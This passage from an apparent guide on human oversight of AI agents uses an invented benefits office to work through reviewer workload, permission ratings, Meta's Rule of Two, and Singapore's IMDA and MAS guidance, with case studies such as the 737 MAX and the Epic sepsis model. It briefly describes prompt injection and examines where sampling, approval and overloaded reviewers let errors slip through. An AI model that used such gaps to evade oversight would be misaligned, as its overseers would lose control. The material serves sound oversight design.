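The benefits office can estimate how much staff time its reviews would take. Suppose it notices 40 changes a year and a full reassessment takes 30 staff hours. Fully reassessing after every change would take 1,200 hours. The reviewers have 500 spare hours a year (2 hours a day over 250 working days), so they could not do this without new staff. With the three outcomes, the office might record 30 changes at 15 minutes each, re-examine parts of the requirement 8 times at 6 hours each, and carry out 2 full reassessments. This would take 7.5 + 48 + 60 = 115.5 hours, less than a quarter of the spare time.

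Advance planning can reduce this further. The office knows that benefit rates change every spring, so it can write a plan for staff to update the test messages, run them through the agent, and have both reviewers check the first 100 replies that mention the new rates. The plan also sets the number of errors at which the agent must stop answering questions about rates. If errors stay below that number, the office only needs to record the change. Suppose a set of such plans takes 10 hours to write and turns five of the partial re-examinations into records. Each of those changes then takes 15 minutes instead of 6 hours. This saves 28.75 hours in total, or 18.75 hours in the first year after subtracting the writing time.

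This reply covers only changes that people can foresee and effects they thought to test. The update in the hospital case followed its plan and still disturbed the other systems, because the plan covered only System A. A plan can also be so broad that almost any update fits it. The FDA's approach suggests fixing this by naming each planned change and attaching a test that it can fail. Changes without such a test still need to be assessed with the four questions.

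## Setting oversight for new data sources and new agent actions

When an agent gets a new permission or data source, at least one assumption behind an oversight requirement usually becomes doubtful, so the organisation has to decide what people will check from then on. Staff first list what the agent will be able to read, reach and do. They then rate each new action and either choose how people will oversee it or refuse the permission.

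### Listing what the agent can read, reach and do

The first part of the list covers the data the agent can read, the second covers the systems it can connect to inside and outside the organisation, and the third covers everything it can change, send, spend or delete in those systems. Two agents may use the same database of addresses, but only the one that can overwrite an address, rather than just look it up, can cause someone's post to go to the wrong house.

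The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, separates an agent's range of permitted actions from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides its own steps. In the framework, tools and permissions determine the range of actions, while instructions and the level of human involvement determine autonomy. The list should record both, because two agents with the same permission to make payments carry different risks if one follows a fixed procedure and the other decides whom to pay.

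Staff should take the list from the permissions that the software enforces, because a written instruction to change only addresses does not stop an agent whose account can also change bank details. The problem is greatest with agents that operate a computer through its screen and browser, because they can do whatever a person could do from the same account.

Each entry then needs a reason. IMDA advises giving an agent only the tools and data that its task requires, and says that users should not be able to grant it more authority than they have themselves. Ravi Menon, a former head of Singapore's central bank, asked why an agent handling clients' money should have looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager (reported in Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). At the benefits office, a new clerk probably could not pay €5,000 without a second signature, so the office would need a good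 reason to let the agent do it.

### Rating each new action

Four ratings cover most of what the office needs to know about an action.

- **Severity** is the worst harm that one wrong action could plausibly do, together with the number of people a repeated error could reach before anyone stopped it.
- **Reversibility** is whether the office can undo the action, at what cost, and whose cooperation it needs. Restoring a database entry does not retrieve a letter that has already gone to the old address.
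- **Time until an error shows** is how long it would normally take for somebody to notice. The office compares this with the time available for reversal. If a bank can recall a payment for two days and residents usually report errors after a week, the payment is irreversible in practice.
- **Visibility** is whether a reviewer could tell a right action from a wrong one with the information on the screen.

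The risk table in the January version of IMDA's framework includes reversibility, access to sensitive data and the tolerance for error in the field of use. It also lists factors that make errors more likely, such as a complex task or exposure to outside systems. Time and visibility are not in the table, but they matter when choosing oversight because they determine whether a person can act on an error.

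The table below applies the ratings to actions that the invented office might consider.

| New action | Severity | Can the office undo it? | When an error shows | Can a reviewer see it? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a note to a resident's file | Low | Yes, by deleting the note | Weeks later | Yes, beside the resident's message | Later review of a sample |
| Change an address | Medium, because private letters may reach a stranger | Yes, until the next letter goes out | Weeks later | Yes, if the screen shows the message and the old address | Prior approval |
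| Send a reminder to 2,000 residents | Low for each person, but many people | No | Within minutes | Yes, in the first few messages | Prior approval of the text, then live monitoring |
| Close a case because documents are missing | High, because payments stop | Partly, but rent may already be overdue | Weeks later | No, because documents that came by post are not on the screen | Refuse the permission |

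Adding the ratings into a single score would hide important differences. Suppose the office scores each factor from 1 to 3, where 3 is the worst. An action that scores 3 for severity, 3 for reversibility and 1 for the other two gets 8 points, and so does an action that scores 2 on all four. The first could do serious and permanent harm that a reviewer would easily spot beforehand, so it needs prior approval. Later review might be enough for the second.

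### Choosing between approval, monitoring, sampling and refusal

Prior approval suits actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo, provided that the reviewer can spot the error and the work can wait. It takes the most staff time. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of a banking customer-service agent's variable running costs. Pan acknowledges that the figures will differ elsewhere, and his company, as a software vendor, has an interest in leaner oversight. But the finding helps explain why managers want to limit approval to the actions that need it.

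Live monitoring leaves enough time to react only if the agent works slowly enough. If the agent sends its 2,000 reminders at 10 a minute, and a reviewer needs 5 minutes to notice a fault and stop it, about 50 faulty messages go out. If it sends all 2,000 in one minute, they are gone before the reviewer can act. The office also has to know that stopping halfway is safe, which is true of sending reminders but may not be true of moving records from one database to another.

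When actions are frequent and minor, reviewers can check only a sample of them afterwards. Sampling is much more likely to reveal a fault that affects many actions than a single error. Suppose the agent adds 150 notes a day, 1% of them wrong, and a reviewer checks 30 at random and recognises 80% of the errors she sees. Her chance of finding at least one error on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.8)^30, or about 21%. If a fault raises the error rate to 10%, the chance rises to about 92%. Sampling therefore suits the notes, where one mistake does little harm, but is a poor way to protect a resident from one wrong decision about her rent.

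It is right to refuse a permission when the possible harm is serious and no person could see the error in time, or when the agent does not need the permission, however low the risk. The office can often refuse only part of a request. For example, it can let an agent prepare the closure of a case but not carry it out. This still saves most of the clerical work, and a member of staff can look through the post before closing the case. Limits on amounts, recipients or the number of actions per hour also make the worst outcome less severe.

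An approval request also has to be usable. IMDA recommends short, clear requests instead of long logs. The reviewer can approve or reject a simple action, such as opening a database. For an agent's plan, letting the reviewer edit it before the agent proceeds may be more productive. A request to change an address should show the resident's message, the old address and the new one side by side.

### New data, same actions

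Giving an agent new data can change the errors it makes, even if its actions stay the same. Suppose the benefits agent still only drafts replies for approval but can now read residents' payment records and documents that landlords upload. The reviewers have been comparing drafts with published guidance, but at least four kinds of error now require other checks.

Records can be out of date. If the payment database updates overnight, the agent may draft a reply at noon telling a resident that the office has not paid her, although the money left that morning. The draft agrees with the record, so a reviewer who compares the two will approve it. The reviewer needs to see when the record was last updated, and the office needs a rule for how old a record may be. A day-old record may be acceptable for an address but not for a payment the resident is waiting for.

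The agent can also match a resident with the wrong record. When two people share a name, every figure in the reply may be correct but belong to the other person. To catch this, the reviewer has to compare a second detail, such as a date of birth or case number. Software can often make that comparison more reliably than a tired person.

When replies draw on private data, reviewers have to check who will read them as well as whether they are accurate. A reply that explains a reduced payment by mentioning a former partner's new income could be entirely accurate and still disclose information the recipient should not see.

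Text written by outsiders may be wrong or self-serving. A landlord may write that a tenant has moved out, and the agent may repeat this as fact. The draft should show which statements come from the landlord's letter so that the reviewer can ask for confirmation. Outsiders' text can also contain wording that the language model treats as an instruction. This weakness, known as prompt injection, affects what the agent can safely do with its other permissions.

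If a quarter of the 400 daily drafts now use a payment record and these checks add one minute to each of those, the reviewers' work rises from 600 to 700 minutes out of 720. That would set off the office's 90% workload trigger.

### Permissions in combination

Like payment records and attachments, other permissions can be dangerous only in combination. In many accounts departments, the person who registers a new supplier is not allowed to pay it, because someone with both powers could pay an invented company. It makes sense to separate an agent's power to change a resident's bank details from its power to make payments, even if nobody suspects fraud, because an agent with both could misread one message and redirect the money with no further check.

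An organisation with 10 permissions on its list has 45 possible pairs, which is a lot to examine at once. But when it adds an eleventh, it only has to compare the new permission with the 10 existing ones. Checking pairs can miss risks that arise only from three permissions together.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses one such group of three. Meta calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness of all large language models. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse it, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

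- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

A session here means a period of work that starts with no earlier material in the model's context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

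At the start, the benefits agent has A, because anyone can write to the office, and C, because it sends replies. It lacks B, because it draws only on published guidance. Access to payment records adds B, and the two reviewers' approval of each reply then becomes the supervision that the rule requires. If a manager later proposes to send replies first and review a sample afterwards, the change would remove the safeguard that made access to the records acceptable under the rule, even though it may look small.

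The office could also remove or restrict one of the properties. Meta's examples include an email agent that reads messages only from trusted senders, a research agent that works in a closed environment without private data, and a travel agent that asks the user to confirm every booking. The benefits office could likewise use an agent with no access to records for general questions and have staff answer questions about individual payments.

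The rule is attractive because a team can apply it at the design stage with three yes-or-no questions. It also has limits, several of which Meta acknowledges. It addresses the most serious consequences of prompt injection, but not an agent's ordinary mistakes, invented facts or excessive permissions. An agent that reads only trusted data can still delete the wrong file, so the four ratings remain necessary. A design that complies with the rule can also fail because a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta expects the rule to suit some useful agents poorly, such as those that work in the background, where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta is researching whether other AI systems could supervise these agents.

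The definition of a session can also cause problems. If an agent saves notes in one session and reads them in the next, untrustworthy text may then look like the agent's own material. The office would have to treat those notes as untrustworthy input.

### Singapore's guidance on checkpoints

The January version of IMDA's framework describes four kinds of checkpoint at which an organisation might require human approval:

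- High-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in health care.
- Irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments.
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's area of work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

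Under the framework, the benefits office could approve only some replies and payments, although a strict reading of the second item would require it to approve all of them. The framework presents the four kinds as examples and says that continuous human oversight of all agents' work becomes impractical at scale. One of its levels of human involvement requires approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. An organisation can therefore use the list to find where checkpoints may be needed, and set the threshold for approval based on its own assessment of the risk.

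IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026 and updated it in June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Its summary still recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regular audits of whether human oversight works. The revision adds practices against automation bias, including monitoring override rates and response times. It also adds recommendations on managing changes, because a small change can have a large effect in a complex system.

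The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, set firmer expectations for financial firms when it issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that the guidelines apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, and that institutions have to meet them in two phases, from October 2027 and by October 2028. Institutions should apply controls in proportion to the risk and review them regularly. The controls include human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management.

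The consultation draft from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS, 2025) asked institutions to rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that, under the final text, a risk assessment considers the possible consequences of poor performance and the autonomy the institution has granted. An inventory must show the approved uses of each system and the people accountable for it. Basic policies are enough for proofreading emails, while credit decisions call for stricter controls. A bank that let a drafting assistant approve loans would therefore have to update its inventory, risk rating and controls. The Business Times reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents.

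MAS has also published a proposal specifically for agents, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which it developed with financial and technology companies. It imposes no requirements, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. The proposal covers what an agent has authority to do, how the institution assesses each proposed action before it takes effect, and which records it keeps. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that SAFR starts from the observation that agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene in practice. Software would therefore compare each action with limits that the institution set beforehand. According to Fintech News Singapore, the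 framework sets out how institutions trigger human review before an agent acts. This resembles prior approval for selected actions, so oversight depends largely on the rule that selects them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Official reports on the Boeing 737 MAX describe how Boeing gave an automated function more authority without adequately re-examining what it expected of the pilots who had to correct the function. This function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the horizontal stabiliser on the aircraft's tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. MCAS relied on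 one sensor at a time, and it could act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted activation and counter it with the normal controls. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in a September 2019 safety recommendation report. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, without simulating the sensor failure that could cause the movement. The pilots therefore did not face the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off, including a shaking control column and alerts about speed and altitude.

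Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, false sensor readings activated MCAS repeatedly. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its final report on the Lion Air crash that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines but were incorrect. Manuals and training had also given pilots no guidance on MCAS. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to one in a simulator in 2012.

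Some people who needed to know about the larger authority did not learn of it. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training requirements said they did not.

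The comparison with AI agents holds on several points. A function can keep its name and purpose while a change in its authority gives people a harder task and less time to do it. A test of how they respond is informative only if it is as confusing as a real failure. The benefits office, for example, would test reviewers on a busy morning with a wrong payment supported by a plausible message and an outdated record. The people who train the reviewers also need to know about new permissions before they take effect.

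The comparison fails on other points. MCAS followed fixed rules, so engineers could in principle work out what it would do with any sensor reading, whereas an agent built on a language model can go wrong in ways nobody has listed. Pilots had seconds to act and could not pause the flight, so they could only monitor and correct the system live. An office can usually hold a payment for an hour, which makes prior approval possible. The crashes also had other causes, including a wrongly calibrated sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, so they do not show the effect of the enlarged authority alone.

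Before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA required changes that made MCAS compare two sensors, act only once per event, and never move the stabiliser further than pilots could counter with the control column. Pilots also received new training, but the redesign made safety depend less on how fast they reacted. Similarly, if reviewers cannot keep up with an agent, an organisation can reduce the agent's authority before asking more of the reviewers.

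### The benefits office lets the agent make payments

Suppose the benefits office is now considering letting the agent make 150 payments a day, averaging €120 each. About 1% would be wrong, or 1.5 payments a day, worth €180 in total. Assume reviewers catch 80% of errors, though the office would have to measure its own rate. A check takes 2 minutes and staff time costs €35 an hour, so each check costs about €1.17.

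Checking all 150 payments takes 5 hours and costs €175. It prevents 80% of the €180 in errors, or €144, so the office spends €31 more than it saves. Suppose staff can identify the 30 riskiest payments, perhaps because the bank account is new or the amount differs sharply from last month's, and these 30 contain 70% of the errors. Checking only these takes one hour and costs €35. It prevents about €101 in errors (1.5 × 70% × 80% × €120).

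| Payments checked before release | Cost per day | Error prevented per day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Riskiest 30 | €35 | €101 | +€66 |
| All 150 | €175 | €144 | −€31 |

The other 120 payments contain only 0.45 errors a day. Checking them would cost €140 and prevent another €43 in losses. On these averages, the office should check the riskiest 30 and leave the rest unchecked.

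The calculation assumes reviewers check payments before the money leaves. If they check the same 30 afterwards and the office recovers half the money, the benefit falls to about €50. The calculation also assumes the ranking continues to identify the risky payments. Checking ten of the other 120 at random each day would test this and cost about €12. Over 100 working days, the reviewers should find about 3 errors in those 1,000 payments. If they find 8, the error rate there is probably closer to 1% than to the expected 0.375%, and the office needs a better way of choosing the risky ones.

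The average of €120 is a poor guide to the harm to a particular resident. An overpayment may cost the city €120 or nothing, depending on whether the resident returns it. An underpayment costs the city nothing at first, but it may leave a family unable to pay the rent. Checking the other 120 payments would cost €140 and catch 0.45 × 80% = 0.36 errors, so it is justified if each error does at least €140 ÷ 0.36, or about €389, of harm. A missed payment of €120 that leads to €300 in late charges would exceed that. The office could therefore add payments to residents with no other income to the group it always checks, even when an error is unlikely.

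Rare large losses are also hard to see in an average. If the agent pays €12,000 instead of €120 once in 200 working days, the loss averages about €60 a day, a third of the error in the original estimate. Such a payment might not rank among the riskiest 30 if the ranking is based only on bank accounts and missing documents. The payment software could catch it more reliably with a fixed limit, holding every payment above €1,000 for approval. With two such payments a day, approval would take 4 minutes a day.

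Errors can also affect many payments at once. An outdated benefit rate could make all 150 payments wrong on the same morning, with €18,000 at stake. Reviewers would probably notice this within the first few checks, but the office can stop the other payments only if they have not already gone out. It should therefore hold the whole day's payments until the reviewers have finished their 30 checks.

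The office cannot decide from the savings alone whether 120 payments can go out without a person's approval. The agent would read messages from outsiders, see private records and move money. Because these are all three properties in Meta's rule, the office would need another reliable check on the payments that nobody reviews. The payment software could release money only to the bank account on file and only up to the amount of the resident's award, with the agent unable to change either. Until that check is in place, a person has to approve all 150 payments. That would take 300 minutes a day, but the two reviewers have only 120 to spare, so for now the office should refuse the permission or grant it for far fewer payments.

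## When new departments join or the reviewing staff changes

The benefits office could not let its agent make payments because two reviewers lacked the time to approve them. The same shortage can arise without any new permission for the agent, when a second department starts using it or a reviewer leaves. The software stays the same, so the change will not appear in a supplier's notice or a version log.

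### What a new department changes

Suppose the city's housing department wants the agent to draft replies about rent support. Many people who write to the department are behind on their rent, and some have a court date. Even if the agent made mistakes equally often in both departments, they would do more harm in housing, where a reply with the wrong deadline could lead to a family losing its home.

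The agent's error rate may also differ between benefits and tenancies. Everything the office has done to improve the agent, including its standing instructions and the corrections to its guidance pages, concerns benefits. The agent may therefore give good answers about income limits but poor ones about tenancies, and nobody will know until someone who understands tenancies reads the drafts.

That person is probably not one of the present reviewers. In a talk summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argue that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, enough access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. A benefits reviewer who approves a housing draft still has the power and the intentions. But however carefully she reads the draft, she may not realise that a rule it cites applies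 only to council tenants.

The departments also have to agree who can stop the agent. If only the benefits manager can, the housing manager has to ask a colleague who may not see the urgency. If the benefits manager stops the agent over a fault in benefits guidance, housing replies stop too. The office could let each department halt its own drafts immediately and name one person who can halt both when the fault is in something they share. It should also settle who pays for the reviewers. Otherwise, housing adds to the existing reviewers' workload, and they check replies to benefits claimants less carefully.

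### Local tests and the Epic sepsis model

Good results in one setting are weak evidence about another. US hospitals learned this from the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a supplier of patient record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared its scores with what happened to 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 7% of these patients' 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

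The researchers measured the area under the curve, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The Epic model scored 0.63 at Michigan, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its flags were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

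Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. The mix of patients also mattered. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a follow-up study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

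These results are for the first version of the model. In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust using data on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

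The new version is clearly better, but hospitals still can't copy one another's settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to send alerts at a score of 14 and another at 37. If the first had adopted the second's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases than intended. All four health systems had adjusted the model to local patients before using it, so the study does not show how well the model works without that adjustment.

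### Checks before a department joins

The benefits office can run the agent on housing messages without sending its drafts while housing staff continue to write the real replies. Before the department joins, the office would then make these checks:

- A housing specialist marks the errors in 300 drafts chosen at random and records how much harm each error could have done. She also reads a separate set of difficult cases, such as eviction notices. The office reports the two sets separately, because mixing them would distort the error rate.
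- The future reviewers read the same drafts without seeing the specialist's marks. The errors they miss show what they need to learn, or that someone else should review these drafts.
- Someone times the reviews. The reviewers' 1.5 minutes per draft is a figure for benefits questions and may be far too short for housing.
- The housing manager stops the agent during a trial run. The office checks how long this takes and what happens to unfinished drafts.
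- The trial includes a busy period, such as the days after rent falls due.

The number of drafts limits what the office can conclude. Suppose the specialist finds no serious errors in the 300 random drafts. If 1% of all housing drafts contained a serious error, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A rate above 1% is therefore unlikely, but a rate just below that is still possible. At 250 drafts a day, that could mean about two serious errors daily, on average.

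### The capacity calculation

Suppose the trial shows that the housing department would add 250 drafts a day and that a proper review of each takes 3 minutes. That would add 750 minutes of work a day to the present 600. The two reviewers would then have 1,350 minutes of work and 720 minutes to do it in, a load of 188%.

At the original load of 83%, each reviewer does 300 minutes of reviewing a day, so the office would need 1,350 ÷ 300 = 4.5 reviewers. If it kept only two and they had to clear every draft, they could spend an average of 720 ÷ 650, or about 1.1 minutes, on each. Proper review of the mixed work takes an average of 1,350 ÷ 650, or about 2.1 minutes, per draft. If they took that long, about 300 drafts would be left over each day, and after a week about 1,500 residents would be waiting for a reply.

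Drafts can wait a long time even when the load is below 100%, because they arrive unevenly and some take much longer to review than others. A simple queue formula estimates the wait for one reviewer working through her own pile. If drafts arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait before she starts on a draft is the average review time multiplied by load ÷ (1 − load).

| Load | Load ÷ (1 − load) | Average wait at 1.5 minutes per draft |
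|---|---|---|
| 83% | 5 | 7.5 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 13.5 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 28.5 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 2 hours 29 minutes |

At 456 drafts a day, 14% more than the current 400, the present office would reach a load of 95% and the average wait would almost quadruple. Near 100%, reviewers have almost no spare time to catch up after a busy hour, so delays accumulate. Above 100%, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing.

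The formula is a rough guide. If both reviewers take the next draft from a shared list, the waits are about half as long, although they still rise steeply. If messages arrive in bursts, perhaps after the city sends out a round of letters, the waits are longer. A half-hour wait does little harm to someone asking about a form. The greater risk is that reviewers read faster when they see the queue growing, which shortens the wait, so the office's figures don't show the problem.

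### Hiring, sampling, routing and delay

To keep its load at 83%, the office needs 2.5 more reviewers. Their 15 hours of work a day cost €525 at €35 an hour, or €2.10 for each housing draft. If the office can't hire part-time, it must choose between a total of four reviewers, at a load of 94%, and five, at 75%. New reviewers also need training. If each trainee takes an hour of an experienced colleague's day, two trainees use up the 120 minutes that the present reviewers have to spare. The office therefore has to train the new staff before the housing drafts arrive.

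Sampling takes much less reviewer time. Within the office's 90% workload limit, the reviewers could spend 48 minutes a day reading housing replies that the agent had already sent, enough for 16. If 2% of the 250 daily replies are wrong, 5 wrong replies go out every day, and the sample includes one about every three days.

With routing by risk, drafts that could do serious harm need a reviewer's approval, and the reviewers sample the rest. Suppose 50 of the 250 housing drafts concern arrears or evictions and take 5 minutes each, while the other 200 take 2.5 minutes each, which keeps the average at 3 minutes. The 50 risky drafts add 250 minutes to the present 600, bringing the load for two reviewers to 118% of their capacity. A third reviewer who knows housing would bring it down to 79%, or 88% if the three also read 40 of the other drafts each day. The remaining 160 go out unread, so the daily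 sample also has to test the sorting, as with the payments, because the sorting could miss an urgent case, such as a tenant who asks for a form and mentions only in the last line that the bailiffs are coming on Thursday.

| Option | Reviewers | Load | Housing drafts sent without any reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything with present staff | 2 | 188% | None officially, but reviewers must rush |
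| Hire | 4.5 | 83% | None |
| Read a sample afterwards | 2 | 90% | 234 a day |
| Route by risk and add one reviewer | 3 | 88% | 160 a day |
| Delay adoption | 2 | 83% | None, as housing staff write the replies |

Delay keeps the present oversight intact, but the housing department gets no benefit from the agent in the meantime, and its residents may wait longer for replies. Delay makes most sense when the office uses the time to run the local test and hire. The office could wait until it has found a housing specialist, then use the agent for arrears and eviction messages with prior approval. It could add the simpler messages once the test shows that an error in them does little harm.

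### Sudden changes in workload

Workload can also change less predictably than it does when a new department joins. In early 2020, the workload from the first Epic sepsis model changed within weeks, though the hospitals had not extended the model to anyone new. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Between three weeks before that case and three weeks after it, the number of patients across the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

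The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. A planner who looked only at patient numbers would have missed this and expected the work to decrease. Many of the extra alerts may have been justified, though the researchers did not test their accuracy. But nurses have to respond to correct alerts as well as false ones, and the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

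The revised model has not removed this burden. In the 2026 tests, Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

### A reviewer leaves

If one of the benefits office's two reviewers resigns, the other has 360 minutes a day for 600 minutes of work, a load of 167%. She can give each draft only 0.9 minutes. Sick leave has the same effect while it lasts. The oversight requirement should therefore state what happens below full staffing. At the 90% limit, one reviewer can handle 216 drafts a day, so the office could cap the agent at that number and have other staff write the remaining replies.

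Replacing a reviewer who leaves restores the hours available for review, but the new reviewer may not know things the previous one never wrote down, such as that the agent confuses two similar allowances. Before leaving, the departing reviewer could explain her last 50 corrections to her successor. The successor could then review old drafts whose errors the office already knows, and start approving real replies alone only when she finds most of those errors.

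A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how staff cuts can weaken oversight in ways that a job description does not reveal. In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the automated system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. The car's operator was supposed to watch the road and take over when needed, but she was looking at her phone until about one second before the car hit Herzberg.

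Until autumn 2017, Uber put two operators in each car, one behind the wheel and one who mainly recorded events for the engineers. Uber then removed the second operator. Managers could use cameras inside the cars to check afterwards whether the remaining operator had been paying attention, but the NTSB found that they rarely did. It concluded that Uber's oversight of its operators was ineffective and that removing the second person had made this worse. Uber also lacked adequate measures to counter the complacency people develop when watching a machine that usually works.

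The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors. Nobody can know whether a second operator, who might have been looking at a laptop, would have seen Herzberg in time. But that person would probably have noticed a colleague repeatedly looking at a phone. Uber lost this informal check when it reassigned the recording work, and did not replace it. After the crash, Uber returned to two operators and installed equipment that warned them when they looked away. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Prosecutors had earlier found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

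In the benefits office, by contrast, the two reviewers divide the drafts, so only one of them reads each draft even at full staffing. When one leaves, the office mainly loses reviewing time. It also loses small unwritten checks, such as one reviewer asking the other about an odd reply. A manager who plans to cut one of the posts can ask both reviewers what they do for each other and decide who will do it afterwards.

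### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Even a full staff with enough time may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that volunteers searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare, often before they had searched long enough to find one.

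Later experiments tested the explanation. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect nearly disappeared when people could correct their last answer. This suggested that many misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "no" button. In 2009, Michael Van Wert, Todd Horowitz and Wolfe found that people searching more realistic images of luggage still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves.

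Professionals show the effect too. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans and colleagues mixed test mammograms into the normal work of a breast screening service, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. They missed 12% when they read the same set of images in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer. However, a 2003 laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy when they varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28%.

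All these people were searching images, which is a different task from reading a draft letter. It is reasonable to infer that reviewers of text also look less hard when they rarely find anything. The laboratory figures illustrate what this could mean for the benefits office. If 10% of its 400 daily drafts contained an error and reviewers missed 16% of those errors, about 6.4 wrong replies would go out each day. If a better model reduced the error rate to 1% and reviewers then missed 30%, the number would fall to 1.2.

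The better model is still a clear improvement. It makes a tenth as many errors, but the number of wrong replies falls only to about a fifth, because each remaining error is almost twice as likely to get past the reviewer. This matters when the remaining errors are the serious ones, or when the office has justified a new permission by assuming that reviewers still catch the same share of errors. An organisation should therefore measure the catch rate again after a large improvement in accuracy.

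### Do reviewers lose their skills?

Reviewers also need to be able to do the work without the AI. Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting errors from handover, in which people take over because the system has failed or reached the limit of its competence. If the benefits agent is down for a week, somebody has to write the replies from scratch. A reviewer who has spent two years only approving drafts may be slow at this.

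The best-known evidence that regular use of AI can weaken people's unaided skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that in late 2021 began using AI to point out growths, with the software on some days and off on others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

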